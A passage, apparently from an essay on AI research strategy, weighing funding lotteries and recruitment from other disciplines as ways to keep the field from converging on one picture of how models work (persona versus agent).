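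**Funding lotteries** protect against reviewers who all prefer the same picture. In a typical design, reviewers reject the weak proposals and draw lots among the rest, sometimes after funding a few outstanding ones. But a lottery can't add variety that the applications lack. If 90 of 100 acceptable proposals assume the persona picture and 10 assume the agent picture, a draw for 20 grants will fund two agent proposals on average, and none almost 10% of the time. The funder could guarantee grants for agent proposals by holding a separate draw for each picture, but would then be back to deciding which pictures to include.

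Choosing proposals by lottery is most useful when reviewers cannot tell good ones from very good ones, since otherwise it loses some of the value of their judgement. A funder could test whether reviewers can tell the difference by having them rank the proposals before the draw and checking several years later whether the highly ranked projects did better.

**Recruitment from other disciplines** can bring in evidence that nobody in the field has. In the cascade model, a well-informed person who arrives late can break a mistaken consensus because she has reason to trust her own evidence over other people's choices. A biologist who has studied how organisms reuse old structures might notice a flaw in the argument that training adapts existing characters. However, newcomers usually learn a field from its courses and most-cited papers, and may absorb the prevailing picture along with the methods.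 They could instead start with the raw results and write down their own explanations before reading the field's. People in the field will probably have already considered and rejected most of these ideas, so someone has to be willing to read through them to find the few that are new.
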